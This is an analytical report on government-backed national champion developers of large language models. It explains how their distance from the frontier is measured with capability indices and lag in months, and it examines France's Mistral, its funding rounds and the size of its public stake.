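# National champion strategies for building frontier language models: the track record

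## What a national champion in language models is

A national champion is a company that a government singles out and supports to give the country a strong producer of its own in some industry. Governments have long done this with aircraft, steel and computers. Since about 2023, several have done it with large language models, the AI systems that read and write text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada have each backed a firm, a laboratory or a consortium, hoping to get a national model.

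They share a worry that advanced AI is concentrated in the United States and China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of government AI projects, reports in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that the two countries hold 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, and that their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

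### What it takes to build one

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Language models are the most common kind. A foundation model contains a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights, often hundreds of billions of them, so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

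The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months and, for the leading models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers, which takes fewer chips but a lot of skilled labour. A developer therefore needs chips, data, researchers and money, and most of the money goes on chips. The field uses "compute" to mean computing power, whether counted in chips, operations or dollars. At the American company Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, compute costs more than everything else combined, including salaries and marketing, according to *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks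 AI spending.

A developer has to spend much more than the price of a single training run. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, pre-trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, or roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for a somewhat weaker chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), the run would cost perhaps $3 million to $8 million. Yet Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs took about 23 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute, and about 12 percent of the $216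 million Z.ai spent.

A subsidy that pays for one training run therefore pays for a small part of the work. A follower can skip some of the experiments by copying what worked for the leaders, and if it can skip enough of them, a modest public budget could achieve a lot. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this, reasoning that a company that copies should use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The leaders' costs keep rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

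Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and retrain these "open-weight" models for other purposes. Other developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to settle questions of training data and safety early, because they cannot withdraw published weights or revise the choices behind them.

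Instead of backing a champion, a government can take a foreign open-weight model and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on local data, at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. CNAS could identify the starting model in 25 state-backed projects, and 14 of them used Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. Still, about 40 percent of the model projects in the index now train from scratch, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), because governments worry that foreign providers may cut them off. That worry is reasonable for future versions, but a model that a country has already downloaded will keep working whatever its maker later decides.

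### The definition and its neighbours

A national champion in language models is a firm, laboratory or consortium that a government chooses and supports so that the country has its own developer of large AI models.

Support, or state backing, means any deliberate public help. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) has a useful test for whether such help is real. A project must have both a document, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and a contribution, such as money, land, chips or a state institution that runs the project. Speeches and press releases about "strategic partnerships" don't count. This report uses a slightly wider definition that includes diplomatic and regulatory help, which can be worth more than a grant if it gets a company chips it could not otherwise buy.

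A country can have sovereign AI without a national champion, though people often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run, change and keep using without another country's permission. A ministry that fine-tunes Llama on its own servers, for example, gains some sovereignty without a national developer. Of the 184 projects in the CNAS index in mid-2026, 59 percent involved infrastructure such as data centres and only 32 percent involved models. Definitions of sovereignty also vary. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an essay from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates "harder" definitions, which require every component to be domestic, from "softer" ones, which require only some strategic control over dependencies. Almost no country could meet the harder standard. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026),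 in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, call it structurally infeasible because minerals, chips, networks and talent come from different places.

Public research computing differs from a champion policy because the state pays for the machine but doesn't pick a developer. France's Adastra2, an extension of a state supercomputer in Montpellier, has 112 AMD processors, and academic and industry researchers can apply for time on it through a national allocation scheme. The same chips would serve a champion policy if the government reserved them for one company to build one model. India's programme comes close to that. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission as pairing state-backed computing with private developers such as Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages.

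Ministries in many countries buy AI tools from private laboratories as they buy word processors. CNAS excludes these purchases when they add nothing to domestic capability, even if the supplier has fine-tuned the product for the ministry. A sound test is whether the ministry would have been as happy with a foreign supplier. If so, the government is buying a product rather than backing a national champion.

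### What each kind of support lets a government control

Most of the tools governments use to support national champions predate language models. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the record of a discussion among competition authorities, lists subsidies, public procurement, easy credit, arranged mergers, exemptions from competition law and opposition to foreign takeovers. The one important addition for language models is subsidised chips.

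A government can attach conditions to a grant and pay it in instalments as the developer meets them, but it loses most of its control after the last payment. Subsidised chips work in much the same way, except that the government can also take the chips back and reassign them. Neither gives the government much say if the company later wants to sell itself to a foreign buyer.

Equity can give a government control over a champion, depending on the size of the stake and the terms of the shares. A public investor may get a board seat or a veto over a sale, and a share of any gains. A small holding next to large private investors gives it more information than control. Outright state ownership gives the most control, because the government then appoints the management, sets the aims and decides whether to publish the weights. But it can also lead to bad management, and the OECD's background paper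 attributes the failure of many champions to a lack of accountability and to irrational decisions by politicised managers.

A government that buys from its champion can specify where the software runs, who sees the data and which languages it must handle. Relying on this revenue also tends to steer the company towards what ministries need, which is seldom the largest model in the world.

Diplomatic and regulatory help costs the treasury little. A government can press another state for a chip export licence, argue for a lighter rule, or take a founder to a summit. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, attended the G7 summit of large economies in France in June 2026, according to eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026). It is hard to attach conditions to such favours, except when a state has the legal power to block a takeover. Without that power,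 a government may fail to stop one, as Spain's did after backing a domestic merger in 2006 to keep the energy company Endesa out of foreign hands.

### Some hard cases

Mistral, the French developer, raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round that the South Korean electronics company Samsung backed, as Kobie reported in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (2026). Most of its money is private, but it still counts as a national champion because the state chose and supported it for a national purpose, and the definition sets no minimum share of the funding. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has held shares in Mistral since its early rounds. Those shares alone would prove little, because Bpifrance invests in a great many French companies, but state contracts and presidential promotion distinguish Mistral from the bank's other investments. Mistral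 could plausibly have existed without the state, so it is a weak test of what public money achieves.

A university laboratory usually isn't a national champion, because professors get grants to answer research questions. CNAS excludes research grants for that reason unless they directly fund a national capability, such as a model that the public can use. A laboratory does count when the state gives it the job of building such a capability. BharatGen, a government-funded consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is a champion in the same sense as Sarvam. It built Param2, one of the models that India presented at its AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, a state research body that trains the Falcon models from scratch and publishes them, is also a champion. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists Falcon's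 funding as undisclosed but probably large.

A company that wins a competition is harder to classify, because the usual complaint about champions is that officials pick favourites, and the winner could be said to have earned its position. South Korea's science ministry ran a contest among consortia for the right to build the national model, and A.X K1 came out of that programme. According to the OECD's paper, European competition policy does not object in principle to a champion that rises through free-market competition. In a state contest, however, officials write the rules and choose the judges, and the prize is public support. The entrants that receive that support are champions for as long as it lasts, and a country can have several at once.

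### Why governments do it, and what happened before

Governments everywhere give much the same reasons for backing a national champion. Tanner and colleagues list four: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value, making models reflect local language, law and norms, and gaining influence over international rule-making. Prestige belongs with the last, although officials rarely mention it in strategy documents.

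These reasons don't all require a champion. Language is the clearest example. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier (the best models in the world), to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's models. For secure access, a country needs a model it can run itself, which may be a foreign open model. The industrial argument is the strongest reason to have a domestic company that can compete with the leaders, but it's also the most expensive to act on. Tanner and colleagues warn that such projects can become stranded or underused investments.

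Industrial national champions have both succeeded and failed. Brazil created the aircraft maker Embraer as a state company in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994. By the time of the OECD's discussion in 2009, aircraft were Brazil's top export. Europe's Airbus is the better-known success. In computers, the British government oversaw the merger of several domestic firms into ICL in 1968 and granted subsidies for research. *National champions*, an encyclopedia article, reports that ICL's challenge to the American company IBM in the 1970s failed, as did those of France's Bull and Italy's Olivetti. The closest precedent in software is Quaero, a search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 as an answer to Google. Germany left within two years, and the project produced no serious rival to Google.

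The OECD's background paper found the general case for creating champions weak. That case assumes that bigger firms are more efficient, that markets fail to produce firms big enough, that firms have too little reason to merge on their own, and that governments can tell which firm to back. The first assumption holds better for language models than it did for steel or computers, since more compute has reliably produced better models. But picking the right firm is no easier for governments than it was in 1968. There is also less time, because a leading language model is out of date within months, while an aircraft can sell for decades.

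The table gives each country's champion or champions and the main instrument its government used.

| Country | Champion or champions | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Public equity, with state contracts |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha | Procurement and political support |
| Canada | Cohere | Subsidised compute |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute and other state-backed laboratories | State ownership |
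| South Korea | Several consortia, including SK Telecom's | Grants and subsidised compute, through a competition |
| Japan | A consortium of companies that includes SoftBank | Subsidies |
| India | Sarvam AI, BharatGen | Subsidised compute and grants |

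## What counts as reaching the frontier, and where each country's best model stands

The frontier is the capability level of the best general models in the world at a given date. A model's distance from it can mean the gap in training compute, the model's score as a share of the top score, its rank, or its capability lag, which is the time between the first model anywhere to reach a given score and the champion's first model to reach it. These measures often give different results for the same model. All except training compute depend on a single score for general capability, and the two most useful scores come from Epoch AI and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

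### How the two indices work

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Any one benchmark goes out of date, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview, into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

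expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Software then finds the values of c, d and k that best fit all the results at once, so a benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks they took.

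The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Each new batch of results also shifts the old scores slightly. Mistral Medium 3 had 135 points in Epoch AI's data from September 2026, but 133 on its *Mistral Medium 3* page in December.

Artificial Analysis takes the simpler approach of running the tests itself and averaging the results with fixed weights. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index has nine tests. According to Raschka, who writes about how language models work, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the total. Among the tests he lists, AA-Briefcase, which covers office work by AI agents, and FrontierCode 2.0, which covers software engineering, have the largest weights, at 15 percent each.

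A fixed average is easy to understand, but scores from different versions can't be compared once the company replaces tests that have become too easy. VentureBeat reported that top models fell from 73 points to 50 or below when version 4.0 came in. In August 2026, SK Telecom's A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1, had 35 points on version 4.1.1, according to *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026). The model's weights haven't changed, but it has 9 points on the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*.

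Both indices miss things that matter to governments with national champions. The Intelligence Index uses English text, so good Korean or Hindi doesn't raise a model's score, though it is often one of the reasons for having a champion. The index also leaves out cost. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the top score, but Artificial Analysis paid $3.26 per task to run Astra and $7.63 to run Fable. Kim quotes a member of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee who doubts that such quick tests can fully measure how well an AI agent does real work. The newest version partly addresses that objection by emphasizing agents.

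The ECI also leaves out many champions, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and concentrates on models that might plausibly be at the frontier. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field. It runs some tests itself, but other results come from developers, who may pick the flattering ones. It also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI overstates the capabilities of most of the national champions it covers, because most of them publish their weights.

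### Compute, share and rank

Training compute is the only measure that needs no benchmark. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in its training data. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their weights for any one token. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* describes a South Korean model with 250 billion weights, of which 15 billion are active at a time, and about 12 trillion training tokens. The rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

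But compute measures effort rather than results. Solar Open 2 had 37 points in August 2026, two more than A.X K2, although A.X K2 has nearly three times as many weights and twice as many active weights. The leading companies also keep their compute figures secret, so a government can't easily set a target to match them. Epoch AI's data comparing American and Chinese models, for example, left the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 blank.

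South Korea aims for 95 percent of the leading models' scores. A model that meets this target can fall below it when a stronger one is released. When Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July 2026, it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, exactly 95 percent of the 60 scored by the leader, Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 61, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported, and Kimi K3 fell to 93 percent. In August, the four models in South Korea's own contest had between 51 and 77 percent of the top score.

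A model's share of the top score also depends on how hard the tests are. A.X K2's 35 points were 57 percent of the top score in August. On the current version it has 9 points, which is at most 35 percent of the top score, because Mistral Large 4 has 26 and isn't the leader. Newer rivals explain part of that fall, and harder tests explain the rest. On the ECI, percentages of the top score are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, as it is with degrees Celsius. For example, GPT-4, from March 2023, still has more than 70 percent of the record ECI score.

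A model's rank depends on which other models are listed. LG's K-EXAONE came "seventh globally" with 32 points, but only among open-weight models, according to Digital Today. A company also ranks lower when its rivals release many versions. Epoch AI's *Models* page shows that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the ten highest ECI scores in September 2026, so counting only the top ten would have excluded Google. By 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

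A high rank was easier to get in the early years, when few companies had caught up with GPT-4. Mistral Large ranked third of 43 models when it came out in February 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* page, although GPT-4 had reached the same score more than eleven months earlier, in March 2023. Mistral Large 2 ranked fourth of 68 when it came out in July 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* page, but it was only three and a half months behind the first model to reach its score.

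### Measuring the lag in months

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, states the calculation exactly. For a model released on date D with score S, the lag is D minus T, where T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached S or more. For national champions it makes sense to count every earlier model, open or closed.

A rough shortcut is to convert points into months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put the record at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If a champion had released a model with 160 points that day, it would have been 14 points behind, or about a year on this trend.

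The frontier first passed 160 on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 points, so the champion would be about six and a half months behind, little more than half of what the shortcut gives. The shortcut fails because the frontier doesn't rise at a steady speed. The trend line was at 160 in late April and would have reached 168 by mid-November. The other six points come from a jump above the trend, and dividing them by 14 overstates the delay by about five months.

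Epoch AI's own averages have the same mismatch. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, which would equal nearly seven months of progress at the trend rate. But when Epoch AI measured the delay directly, it found an average of four months.

Measuring the lag in months also has weaknesses, especially when the frontier is barely moving. Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 122.6 to 129.2. GPT-4 passed the lower figure sixteen months before Mistral Large 2 came out, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the higher one a month before, so the central estimate of three and a half months is quite uncertain. The frontier has been moving faster in 2026, so the same error in points makes a smaller difference in months. For the imaginary model at 160, the lag could be about eight months if the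 true score of GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, is slightly above its central estimate.

The measured lag also depends on the index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index by yaroslavvb's count, but on the ECI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier. Lags vary by skill too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the best open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with four months overall.

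Even so, lag is the best of the four measures for judging a champion. It doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero, it still works when the index version changes as long as all the scores come from one version, and a minister can understand it as the time since a customer could first have bought something as good. It is less useful for judging how much the delay matters, because if AI progress speeds up, a constant lag of seven months will hide a growing difference in what the models can do.

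### The newest scored models

The table lists the newest champion models with an independent score. The ECI scores and dates come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except for Claude Fable 5.2. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | Model | Release | Weights (billion) | Score | Lag at release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1,000 | 26 (Intelligence Index 5.0.1) | — | Yes |
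| South Korea | A.X K2 | August 2026 | 692 | 9 (Intelligence Index 5.0.1); 35 (4.1.1) | At least 5 months | Yes |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | By August 2026 | — | 47 (Intelligence Index 4.1.1) | At least 5 months | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A+ | By mid-2026 | 218 | 37 (Intelligence Index, mid-2026 version) | Probably over a year | — |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 11 | 109 (ECI) | At least 14 months | Yes |
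| Germany | No score in the ECI data | — | — | — | — | — |
| Japan | No score in the ECI data | — | — | — | — | — |
| India | No score in the ECI data | — | — | — | — | — |
| United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | — | 174 (ECI) | 0 | No |
| China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | — | 157 (ECI); 57 (Intelligence Index 4.1) | 4 months | — |

The size of Mistral Large 4 comes from The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026), and its score from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. The score is slightly above the median of 23 for open models of similar size, and a big improvement on the 5 points Mistral Medium 3.5 has on the same version of the index. Large 4 is too new for the September ECI data, so the latest lag available for France is Medium 3.5's. That model came out in April 2026 with an ECI score of 142.5, which OpenAI's o1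 had passed sixteen months earlier, in December 2024.

Alibaba, a Chinese company, published the weights of a better open model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, in July 2025, so a French ministry could have been using it nine months before Medium 3.5 existed. For a government whose main aim is secure access, the lag behind the best foreign open model matters most, because it measures what the country gives up by using its own model.

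The South Korean lags are lower bounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 51 on version 4.1 in March 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) says that moving to version 4.1.1 changed most scores by less than a point. So some model had beaten all the South Korean entries at least five months earlier. The true lag may not be much longer for Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies. It ranked tenth in the world and fourth among open-weight models, the best independent result for any of these champions in 2026. A.X K2 scored 12 points lower, so its lag is probably much longer. Solar Open 2 came out on the same day as A.X K2 but has no score on the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Solar Open2 250B* page.

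Canada's figure is the least certain. AI Scroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*, a secondary report, gives Cohere's Command A+ 37.2 points, compared with 39.2 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 61.4 for the leader, Claude Opus 4.8. Command A+ therefore probably lags the frontier by about as much as the Mistral model, but this is only an estimate.

The Falcon entry is an old, small model, and newer models from Abu Dhabi may well do better. Epoch AI's data starts in January 2023, so it can't show whether an earlier model had already reached a Falcon's score, which makes the early Falcon lags look shorter than they were. Falcon-180B, the largest model in that family with a score, came out in September 2023 with 112 points, six months after GPT-4 reached 126.

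The lack of an ECI score for Germany, Japan and India is weak evidence that their models lag the frontier by a long time. A developer with a model close to the frontier would have every reason to get it tested. But a model built mainly for Indian languages might not have the four English benchmark results that the ECI needs, and its developer has little reason to collect them. Without a score, a government also can't show that it got a frontier model.

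According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If reaching the frontier meant having the best model in the world, China would have failed throughout that period, despite having far more researchers and money than any of the seven countries.

### Six outcomes for a national champion

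A champion has reached the frontier if it releases a general model no more than three months after the first model anywhere to get the same score on an index that the developer doesn't control. Benchmark scores that the developer selected for a press release aren't enough. The three-month limit is a judgement based on how long models have led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no other model has led for much more than three months. A model that meets the limit is therefore about as good as one that was recently the best in the world. Mistral Large 2 narrowly missed the limit in 2024.

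A champion has followed at a distance if it keeps training better general models but lags the leaders by more than three months. If the lag stays the same, the champion is improving as fast as the leaders, which is an achievement on a smaller budget. Mistral's lag on the ECI grew from three and a half months with Large 2 to eight with Medium 3 and sixteen with Medium 3.5. Large and Medium are different grades of model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the decline. Large 4 may have reversed the decline.

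A champion has pivoted if it still exists but has replaced its stated aim of building leading general models with another aim. Good evidence would be a statement from the company, followed by a change in what it sells and whom it hires. A new slogan wouldn't count, nor would fine-tuning a foreign model for one customer if the company is still training its own large models from scratch.

Redefining the target is harder to spot, because the project continues while its goal changes. A government may start by promising a world-class model and later celebrate the best one in Europe, the best open one, or the best one in the national language. Showing that the goal changed requires two dated statements of it, preferably from the government and not just the company. A goal that was narrower from the start isn't a redefinition, so BharatGen, for example, shouldn't count as having lowered its ambitions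 unless it once promised to match the leaders.

A champion has merged if it has combined with another company or become part of one. Deal documents make mergers easy to identify, but the important details are who controls the new company, where it trains its models and whether it keeps both model lines. A merger changes ownership, so it can accompany any of the other outcomes. A company may merge to keep competing at the frontier or because it has already stopped.

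A project has stopped if it no longer builds models and has not taken up another aim. Sometimes a project formally closes or loses its government funding. More often there is no announcement, and a reasonable test is then a year without a new general model or a credible date for one. The frontier moves about 14 points in a year, so a model that was close to the best at the start of that year would be far behind by the end.

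A company that pivots away from frontier models has failed to reach the frontier, but the public money may still have been well spent, depending on what the government wanted. If it wanted secure AI for its ministries, a company that switched to providing that may have served the purpose better than one that kept spending on ever larger models. The same pivot defeats the purpose if the government wanted a domestic rival to OpenAI, however many customers the company finds. One test is whether the government would have paid for the new activity if the company had proposed it at the start.

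Companies have good reason to call a retreat a pivot, so the new business should be judged on its results. Contracts that customers renew are better evidence than announcements, and contracts with private customers are better evidence than those with the government that backed the company. A company that changes course while it still has money and a competitive model probably has a view about where the market is going. One that does so after falling a year or more behind the frontier, when investors have stopped paying for large training runs, is more likely to be changing course because its original plan failed.

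## France: Mistral, a private company with public investors

Mistral is the clearest case of a national champion that trails the frontier. It has trained general models from scratch since 2023 but has never had the best one, and by April 2026 its newest model was sixteen months behind the frontier. The French case is a test of whether a company can stay in that position for years or must find another business to fund its model development.

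### How the company began

Mistral nearly began as a public project. In the summer of 2022, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, co-founder of the French health insurer Alan, gave the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page proposal for an AI non-profit with state backing, according to Fortune (2025). He then joined Arthur Mensch, a researcher from Google DeepMind, and two engineers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. They dropped the non-profit idea and started an ordinary company in Paris in April 2023. Before Mistral had a product, Cédric O, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, became a major shareholder and adviser, which gave the company a link to the government.

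### Open weights, closed weights and open again

Mistral's first two models were small, and anyone could download them and use them commercially. In February 2024 the company did not release the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, but sold access to it, partly through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft took a small stake at the same time. Britain's competition authority found the deal too small to investigate, but it drew criticism in the EU, according to BusinessGhana's *What is Mistral AI*.

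| Release | Model | Weights (billion) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 | Open |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | Open |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | — | Closed |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123 | Open for research, paid licence for business |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 | Open |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | about 1,000 | Open, under Mistral's own licence |

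Selling access to a closed model brings in money, and giving away weights doesn't. But openness had given the young Mistral an identity and a way to reach developers in a market that OpenAI and Google dominated, as FW.MEDIA argues in *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026). Closed models also became harder to sell once Chinese companies were giving away strong ones. Mistral still kept the weights of Medium 3 private in May 2025, but it published those of Large 3 in December.

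Large 4 is Mistral's biggest model so far. The company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, two to three times what SK Telecom used to pre-train A.X K1, and Mistral's chips were more powerful. Even at $5 per chip-hour, the run would have cost only about $29 million. Large 3 used 3,000 chips of an older type, so Mistral's training runs are growing, but they remain far smaller than the leaders'.

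Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of post-training. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four Nvidia chips. A ministry could therefore run it on a single server, which matters more to most governments than the model's size. The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union.

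In coding, Large 4 is about level with the best Chinese open models. It scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 40 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It is weaker in cybersecurity, scoring 51 percent on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index against 57 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to Mistral's own chart. It trails the closed models by much more. In a blind comparison of code, human graders preferred Large 4's answer to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22 percent of prompts. Mistral chose which results to publish, so they probably overstate the model's ability, but the comparison with Claude is more believable because it is unfavorable.

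### What the French state did

According to Tech.eu (2026), Bpifrance has joined four of Mistral's funding rounds since 2023, which raised a total of €5.5 billion from all investors. The bank's own contribution was far smaller. Bpifrance (2025) puts its direct investment in all AI companies up to the end of 2024 at just over €1 billion.

The government is also a customer. Mistral has partnerships with the French army and the national job agency, and in January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets the services use Mistral's models. Contracts like these give a young company revenue and a reference for other buyers who worry about security.

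Macron has promoted Mistral more than any other head of state has promoted an AI company of similar size. He called it an example of French genius, according to *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI*, a French press profile from early 2025. He also urged France's largest companies to do business with it and presented it as a main beneficiary of a €109 billion national AI plan, as The Daily Upside reported in *The Dutch Connection*. Private investors pledged most of that money. Several large French companies, including CMA CGM (shipping), Orange (telecoms) and Stellantis (cars), signed partnerships with Mistral, but nobody outside those companies can tell which would have done so without the president's encouragement.

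The state has mostly acted as a partner on computing sites. In May 2025 Mistral joined a venture with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an Emirati investment firm, to build an AI campus near Paris. Mistral has also announced a data centre in Essonne, south of the capital. Direct public spending is modest by comparison. In June 2026 the government announced €655 million for AI as a whole, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA* (2026) called derisory next to American investment.

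### The September 2026 round

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and the co-leads were the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, which was already a shareholder. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the other investors. A year earlier, the company had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

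The valuation rose by about 80 percent in a year, but part of that increase is the new cash. FW.MEDIA calculates that the existing shares gained about 54 percent once that cash is excluded. Mistral hasn't said whether any shareholders sold shares in the round. If they did, the company received less than €3 billion.

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the European Union's attempt to keep its largest technology companies from having to raise money abroad. It aims to raise about €5 billion. The European Commission has promised €1 billion on the same terms as the other investors, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. The rest is to come from pension funds, banks, foundations and other investors. EQT, a Swedish investment company, manages the fund. Vestbee reports that EQT has repeatedly stressed that it will choose investments on commercial grounds, so the Commission's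 money doesn't give it a say in Mistral's research.

No French institution was among the founding investors in the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund*. Mistral is therefore drawing on public and private money from across Europe, and its two latest lead investors are Dutch and South Korean. In a 2025 AFP report carried by Columbia Gorge News, Jean-Baptiste Bouzige, founder of the French data company Ekimetrics, said that nobody could compete in this industry "while remaining strictly French".

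### How much of Mistral is public money

Neither Bpifrance's percentage stake nor the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund's investment has been disclosed, so any figure for the public stake is an estimate, though the valuations set limits on it. At a valuation of €21 billion, each €100 million invested in September 2026 bought just under half a percent of the company.

The 2025 round is the best guide to Bpifrance's share of each round. ASML invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised, which left €0.4 billion for seven other investors. An equal split would have given Bpifrance about 3 percent of the round. Its usual share may have been larger, so the estimate below uses a range of 3 to 10 percent for each of its four rounds. The two earliest of these rounds raised about €0.8 billion together, at valuations of roughly €2 billion and €6 billion. Each later round diluted the bank's existing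 stake. For example, a 1 percent stake before September 2026 became about 0.86 percent afterwards.

In its first deal, the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led a €450 million investment in the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. It could have put more into Mistral, but €1 billion would be a fifth of the fund's target size, a lot to risk on one company.

| Public investor | Assumption | Share of Mistral |
|---|---|---|
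| Bpifrance | 3 to 10 percent of each of four rounds | 1.4 to 4.7 percent |
| European Commission | One-fifth of a fund investment of €0.3 to €1 billion | 0.3 to 1 percent |
| Luxembourg and Belfius, a Belgian state-owned bank | €50 to €100 million between them | 0.2 to 0.5 percent |
| Total | | About 2 to 6 percent |

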